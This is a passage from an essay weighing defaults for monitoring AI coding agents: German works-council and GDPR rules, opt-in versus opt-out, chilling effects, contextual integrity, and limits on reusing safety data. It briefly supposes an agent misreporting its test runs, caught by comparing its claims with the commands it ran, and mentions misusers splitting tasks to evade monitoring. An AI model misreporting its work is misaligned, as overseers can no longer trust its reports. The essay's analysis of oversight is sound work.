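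If the firm has a works council, the elected body that represents employees, it also needs the council's agreement. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a say over technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, even if the employer does not intend to use it that way. In January 2024, Hamburg's labour court rejected a works council's attempt to stop staff using ChatGPT, because staff used private accounts whose records the employer could not see. That reasoning does not cover an agent on a company plan whose logs an administrator can export. The council cannot waive the GDPR's protections, because the CJEU ruled in December 2024 that workplace agreements must meet the same standards.

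The table applies these rules to each purpose.

| Purpose | Likely legal basis | Default the firm can defend |
|---|---|---|
| Sending files the agent needs for a task | Firm's legitimate interests; strictly necessary for the requested service | On |
| Sending usage metrics from laptops to the provider | Consent under section 25 of the TDDDG, the German version of Article 5(3) | Off, with a private opt-in |
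| Letting the provider train on transcripts | Hard to find for staff and client data | Off |
| Provider's monitoring for misuse | Legitimate interests, if necessary and limited | On or required, with notice |
| Firm's own checks for misbehaviour by the agent | Firm's legitimate interests, plus works council agreement | On, with restricted access |
| Using transcripts to rate developers | A separate assessment, plus works council agreement | Off |

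The firm is most likely to break the law unknowingly on usage metrics, because several agents send them unless someone turns them off. German law requires consent from the device's "end user", who is probably the developer, even though the firm owns the laptop. An administrator who leaves the metrics on would then not have given the required consent. Turning them off for the whole company is the safe course.

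The firm has more freedom to look for misbehaviour by the agent. It could have software compare the agent's claims about tests with the commands it ran, and let a reviewer open a session only when the two conflict. This is less intrusive than having managers read transcripts, so it is easier to defend as necessary. The works agreement could also bar the firm from using what it finds to discipline the developer, who would otherwise have a reason to keep the agent's mistakes out of the logs.

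## Arguments for and against each default

A default can be legal and still be unfair. Whether providers should let users refuse monitoring depends largely on who would be harmed by a refusal and whether a user's silence counts as consent.

### Victims who never agreed

The best argument for required monitoring starts with the victims of misuse:

1. People who misuse agents harm others, such as the target of a romance scam, who never accepted the risk.
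2. Users can give up their own protection but not anyone else's.
3. Providers cannot find some serious misuse without monitoring people who would refuse it.
4. The monitoring costs ordinary users less than the harm it prevents.

Therefore a provider may monitor everyone, whether or not they agree.

The first two premises are hard to deny, but alone they would justify far too much. Some people plan crimes in rented homes or over the phone, and their victims have not agreed to anything either. Yet few people would let landlords install cameras or phone companies listen to every call. The argument therefore depends on the third and fourth premises. Outsiders cannot properly test the third without published figures on how much misuse live screening misses. As for the fourth, the burden of monitoring falls almost entirely on innocent people. In the hypothetical service with 500 misusers among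 a million accounts, 1,999 of every 2,000 people monitored had done nothing wrong.

A defender can reply that an agent's provider is more involved than a landlord. A phone company only carries a fraudster's voice, but an agent may write the phishing page and send it out, and a company has good reason to check what its product does to other people. This argument supports examining the agent's outputs and commands more than it supports keeping everything the agent has read. A reviewer may sometimes need the surrounding files to tell a hired security tester from an intruder, but a provider that relies on this argument should at least have to explain why it needs the rest of the transcript.

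### How far the comparison with banks goes

Banks already monitor their customers without letting them opt out. In the United States, a bank must generally report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Treasury's financial crimes unit, and it may not tell the customer. Agent monitoring closely resembles this in one respect, because a single prompt, like a single transfer, often looks ordinary. Money launderers split up large sums, much as some of the groups in Anthropic's threat report split up their tasks.

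However, an agent's transcript reveals far more than a payment record, which shows who paid whom, how much and when. A transcript can contain a company's source code, a half-written resignation letter, an idea the user soon dropped and a stranger's medical details.

Legislators gave banks their duty, and regulators inspect how they carry it out, but an AI provider mostly decides for itself what counts as misuse and can change that definition. The banking duty also covers the whole industry, so a launderer gains little by moving to another bank, whereas a person banned by one AI provider can download an open-weight model.

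Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also differs from the banking rule in who learns of a suspicion. It sends its alerts to the customer, while the banking rule forbids alerting a customer who is the suspect.

The comparison therefore supports compulsory monitoring more strongly when it is subject to public rules and outside inspection than when a provider acts alone. Providers could also bring what their staff learn closer to what a payment record would show by having software read the transcript and report only a category and severity, as in OpenAI's Private Safety Processing.

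### Silence and presumed consent

Opt-out collection has a different justification, which works best for small amounts of technical data:

1. Most people keep whatever setting they are given.
2. Most would accept a minimal collection if someone explained it properly.
3. Those who would not accept it can turn it off.

Therefore leaving it on gives most people what they would have chosen anyway.

Critics answer that silence is not consent. Consent is something a person does, so a prediction that they would agree can't replace it. If your neighbour takes a ladder from your garage without asking, you haven't agreed to it, even if you would happily have lent it to him.

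Users' failure to opt out is also poor evidence for the prediction. *Passive Decisions and Potent Defaults*, by Choi, Laibson and colleagues, models why people stay with a pension default they dislike. Opting out takes more effort on some days than others, so it can make sense to wait for a more convenient time, and many people also procrastinate. In the model, a default far from what someone wants can even leave them better off than a closer one, because it pushes them to act sooner. By the same reasoning, mildly unwelcome data collection could continue for years because it never bothers people enough to look for the setting.

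American privacy law often treats silence as consent. Solove (2024), a law professor, explains in *Murky Consent* that companies post a notice and then treat people as having agreed if they keep doing business with the company or fail to opt out. He borrows Heidi Hurd's description of consent as "moral magic", meaning that it makes otherwise wrongful acts acceptable. He considers most privacy consent fictional and proposes that doubtful consent should give a company only a weak, restricted licence to use the data.

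A defender of opt-out can accept all this and stop claiming that users consent. They can argue instead that the collection is too minor an intrusion to need permission, that it is useful enough to be worth doing, and that anyone who disagrees can turn it off. This resembles the "legitimate interests" basis in EU law. It is a good argument for collecting a weekly crash count, but it fails for transcripts because collecting them is not a minor intrusion.

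Providers could also test the second premise. Russ Cox's standard for Go was whether the vast majority of users would agree after a half-hour explanation. A company could give such an explanation to 400 randomly chosen users and estimate the rate of agreement to within about 5 percentage points, although the people willing to spend half an hour on it might not be typical.

Even if most users would accept a collection, some would object. Suppose that, after a full explanation, 80% of users would accept it and 20% would refuse. Under opt-out, 5% of users have left, all of them objectors, so 15% are sharing data they would not want to share. Under opt-in, 10% have joined, all of them willing, so 70% would share but do not. Opt-out therefore goes against the wishes of far fewer people. But taking data from someone who would object is usually a worse mistake than failing to collect it from someone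 who wouldn't mind. On these figures, opt-in is better for anyone who considers the first mistake more than 70/15, or about 4.7, times as bad as the second. That weighting would be reasonable for whole transcripts but strange for crash counts.

### Ownership, restraint and being watched

The argument for opt-in has three parts, any of which might be enough by itself:

1. People's work and unfinished thoughts belong to them, so others need permission to look.
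2. A company that has to ask will collect less.
3. People who think someone is watching avoid things they have every right to do.

Therefore monitoring should stay off until the user turns it on.

The first premise is the most persuasive, and it is close to Cox's final reason for making Go's telemetry opt-in. But it does little to show whether monitoring for misuse should be opt-in, because owning a document does not entitle anyone to use it in a fraud.

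The second premise is doubtful. Cox himself thought that developers treat an opt-in checkbox as permission to collect more than they need. Claude Code fits his description, since its opt-in survey uploads whole transcripts while its opt-out telemetry leaves out code. This may be because companies ask first when the data is sensitive, but in that case asking still has not limited how much they collect.

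Evidence for the third premise comes from Wikipedia. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined whether people then read less about terrorism. He compared monthly views, from January 2012 to August 2014, of 48 English Wikipedia articles matching terrorism-related keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", that the US Department of Homeland Security tracked on social media. He also asked 415 people online to rate how sensitive each topic was.

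Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the leaks. A simple average can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after. He left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had caused large spikes in its views. For the other 47 articles, views dropped immediately by about 24%. Before the leaks, they had been growing by about 41,000 a month; afterward, they shrank by 26,000 a month.

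Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell that month, by about 15%. Subtracting this leaves a fall of roughly 10% that might be due to the leaks. Penney then narrowed the group to 30 of the most sensitive articles and found an immediate fall in views of about a quarter. He found no reliable fall in views of articles about infrastructure or of Wikipedia's most popular articles. Views of articles on domestic security fell in one version of the analysis, but not after he corrected for the similarity between neighbouring months.

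This is decent evidence of a chilling effect, in which surveillance discourages lawful behaviour, but it is not an experiment. Everyone heard about the leaks at the same time, so Penney had no true control group. The data counts page views, not people, and ends 14 months after the leaks. It doesn't show which countries readers were in or whether they found the same information elsewhere. Some of the fall may also be due to the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, which could have made interest in bombs and terrorism unusually high just before the leaks.

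The study also concerns secret government surveillance. A software company's announcement that it keeps data for 30 days might frighten people less, or more if they expect the government to obtain the data. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) reports that nine participants worried about government access to their conversations about sexual and reproductive health. Some feared that questions about abortion could mark them as criminals, depending on where they lived. Others expected no special treatment. The interviews do not show how many questions participants avoided asking.

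Misuse monitoring is meant to deter some people, such as fraudsters, but it might also deter a nurse from asking about poisons or a security student from asking about malware. Opt-in monitoring reduces this problem only for people who know the setting exists and believe it works, and the Grok Build uploads gave them a reason to doubt that such settings work.

### The limits of managing one's own privacy

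Opt-in relies on people understanding what they accept. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argues that they mostly cannot. He uses "privacy self-management" to mean giving people rights over their data and leaving them to weigh the drawbacks and benefits of each use. Few people read privacy notices, and fewer understand them. Even careful readers deal with too many companies to keep up. Harm also often comes from combining pieces of data that each seemed harmless when the person shared them.

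Coding agents make both problems worse. One developer may use an agent, an editor, several extensions and a cloud service, each with its own terms. A developer who agrees in advance to share a session cannot know which files the agent will open. Asking after the session solves that problem but produces a more biased sample.

Solove describes a dilemma: consent is often not meaningful, but paternalistic rules deny people the freedom to choose even more directly. Supporters of opt-in can fairly reply that if users understand too little to say yes, they also understand too little for their silence to count as agreement, so this objection to consent weakens the case for opt-out at least as much. But a yes does not justify whatever the company does next, so a user who clicks "share" still needs limits that hold even if they never read the terms.

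### Making everyone answer

If users must make an active choice, the company doesn't have to interpret their silence. The argument for this approach is that people want different things and put off decisions, so a company should ask them instead of guessing.

Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, studied a company that had required new employees to state whether they wanted to join its retirement plan, then switched to ordinary opt-in. Requiring a decision raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Three months after being hired, employees who had to decide had savings patterns that took thirty months to appear under opt-in. Many employees who did not join under opt-in were evidently putting off the decision rather than refusing, so failure to opt in is poor evidence of refusal, just as failure to opt out is poor evidence of consent.

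According to Carroll and colleagues, requiring a choice works best when people procrastinate a lot and want very different things. Both conditions are plausible among users of agents. A student with a public hobby project and a freelancer with a client's code, for example, have little reason to make the same choice. But Carroll and colleagues also find that financial illiteracy favours automatic enrolment, because people who don't understand a decision may make it badly, and many users understand transcripts no better than pensions. Automatic enrolment does not carry over easily from pensions to transcripts, though, because an employer can choose a default that is good for the employee, whereas much of the benefit of sharing a transcript goes to the provider and other users. Leaving sharing off by default protects users who cannot judge the risk.

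A required question also loses its value if the company keeps asking until it gets the answer it wants. Suppose that someone who does not want to share has a 5% chance of clicking "yes" each time, just to dismiss the prompt. If the company asks once a month, the chance that they have accepted within a year is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%.

Nearly half of these reluctant users would end up in the data if a "yes" is permanent and a "no" lasts only a month. Making both answers last equally long would fix this. A company that wants to ask again after a year should also ask the people who accepted, and it should ask everyone again if the collection changes significantly. Claude Code's "Don't ask again" button is a simpler protection, but it helps only people who notice it.

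Active choice cannot solve the problem of misuse, because a fraudster will answer "no" to monitoring. It suits training, product research and the study of agents' misbehaviour, where the provider can do without any particular person's data.

### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, looks at where information goes, whereas the arguments so far treat monitoring as a single thing to accept or refuse. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argues that every social setting has norms about information, and that a practice violates privacy when it breaks them. Some norms govern what is appropriate to reveal. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) gives the example of a patient, who appropriately tells a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary. Other norms govern where the information may go next. Bit by Bit's *Privacy*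 points out that many people would not mind their doctor sharing their records with another doctor, but would object if the doctor sold them to a marketing company.

To judge a flow of information, one has to identify the people involved (the subject, the sender and the recipient), the kind of information, and the conditions under which it moves. When a provider keeps a session for safety, the subjects are the user and anyone named in the files, and the recipient is a safety team. The conditions might be that staff read the session only if software flags it and that the provider deletes it after 30 days. Changing the people, the kind of information or the conditions creates a new flow that needs its own justification, even if the provider already holds the data.

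One participant in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* compared training on conversations to a research assistant taking notes in a doctor's office. The comparison is incomplete under contextual integrity, because the patient can see the assistant and ask them to leave, and the assistant has the same duty of confidence as the doctor. A model trained on a conversation, however, might repeat part of it to a stranger years later.

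Connected services can expose other people's data without their consent, even before any of it is reused. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which compares versions of Anthropic's consumer privacy policy, data that Claude retrieves from a connected app becomes part of the user's inputs. A client who sent a freelancer a confidential message expected the freelancer to read it, but may not have expected Claude to process it. The policy makes the user responsible for having the authority to share such data, but few users will ask everyone in their inbox for permission.

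Contextual integrity is weak here because coding agents are too new to have settled norms. Relying on existing norms can also protect bad habits and block good changes. Nissenbaum presumes in favour of established norms but lets a new practice replace them if it better serves the purposes of the setting. The theory is therefore clearer about who has to justify a change than about whether the change is right.

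### May safety data serve another purpose?

When Anthropic introduced required retention, it promised in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) not to use the retained business data to train new Claude models or for any purpose unrelated to safety, which respects the reason for collecting it. Anthropic's consumer policy is looser because its exception for flagged conversations, which applies even to users who have refused training, also covers work to "advance AI safety research".

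Using a fraudster's conversation to train a fraud detector stays close to the original purpose. "AI safety research" could cover much more, including work that changes how a general model behaves. Many flagged conversations are also innocent. In the earlier invented example, 71% of the flags under required monitoring were false, so this exception would mostly override the refusals of people who had done nothing wrong. But a provider needs examples of false alarms to reduce them, and fewer false alarms would mean less intrusion for everyone. The provider could test a corrected classifier on the falsely flagged sessions during the normal retention period without adding them to a permanent training set.

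*Product work* is easier to handle. If a safety reviewer finds a bug that makes an agent delete files, the product engineers need to know about the bug but rarely need the customer's transcript. They can usually reproduce the bug with made-up files or ask the customer for permission to use the transcript.

*Law enforcement* is the hardest case, because protecting victims can be a good reason to tell the police. Since July 8, 2026, the consumer policy has let Anthropic share personal data with the police and others when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for purposes such as preventing serious harm to people or property, or addressing fraud or "other illegal activity". As ConductAtlas shows, the previous version already allowed disclosures to assist government investigations or protect someone's safety, but its list did not include illegal activity in general. Anthropic's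 *Updates to our Privacy Policy* described the change only as adding clarity about when the company may share data with third parties.

On a separate page about government requests, Anthropic promises to disclose user information only under valid legal process, such as a warrant, except in an emergency that may lead to imminent physical harm or death. This promise is compatible with the broader statement, which also covers information that the company volunteers. But someone who read only the narrower promise would misunderstand when the police might see their conversations. Illegal activity ranges from planning a murder to seeking an abortion in a state that bans it, so the wording gives the women in the health study some reason for concern, even if Anthropic never applies it that way.

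### Limits that each side could accept

People who disagree about defaults could still agree on many limits to how the data is used afterwards, because each side's arguments justify only some uses. Protecting victims is a reason to search the data for misuse, but not to use it to improve code completion. Collection that most people would accept because it is minimal stops being minimal when the company finds new uses for the data. Users who consent to one use have not consented to others.

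Several rules follow:

- *Keep safety data for safety.* The provider should not use it to train general models, develop products or sell anything, and a reviewer who finds a product fault should pass on a description, not the transcript. Supporters of required monitoring lose no ability to detect misuse, and supporters of opt-in keep control over every other use.
- *Define "safety" narrowly.* The provider should list the harms it looks for, without revealing the exact signals, and treat broader research on the same data as a separate choice.
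- *Go to the police by a stated rule.* The provider should require legal process when the government asks, and volunteer information only about serious threats to people, under published criteria. Anthropic already publishes counts of government requests that separate demands for prompts and responses from demands for account details. Providers should also publish how often they volunteer information.
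- *Apply new purposes only to new data.* If the policy changes, sessions collected under the old one should stay under it until the provider deletes them.
- *Justify the retention period with results.* If a provider keeps sessions for 30 days, it should record how old the evidence was in the cases it solved. If almost none of it was more than two weeks old, the provider should shorten the period.

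People who object to anyone reading their work would still reject required monitoring under these rules. Some supporters of monitoring would find the rule on police too strict, since it would stop a provider from volunteering evidence of a large fraud that threatens nobody physically. As a compromise, the rules could let the provider warn the victims or freeze the account in such cases, and preserve the evidence while the police apply for a warrant.

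A company's promises about how it will use data also cannot bind a court. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI's obligation to preserve new conversations ended that September. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention (ZDR).
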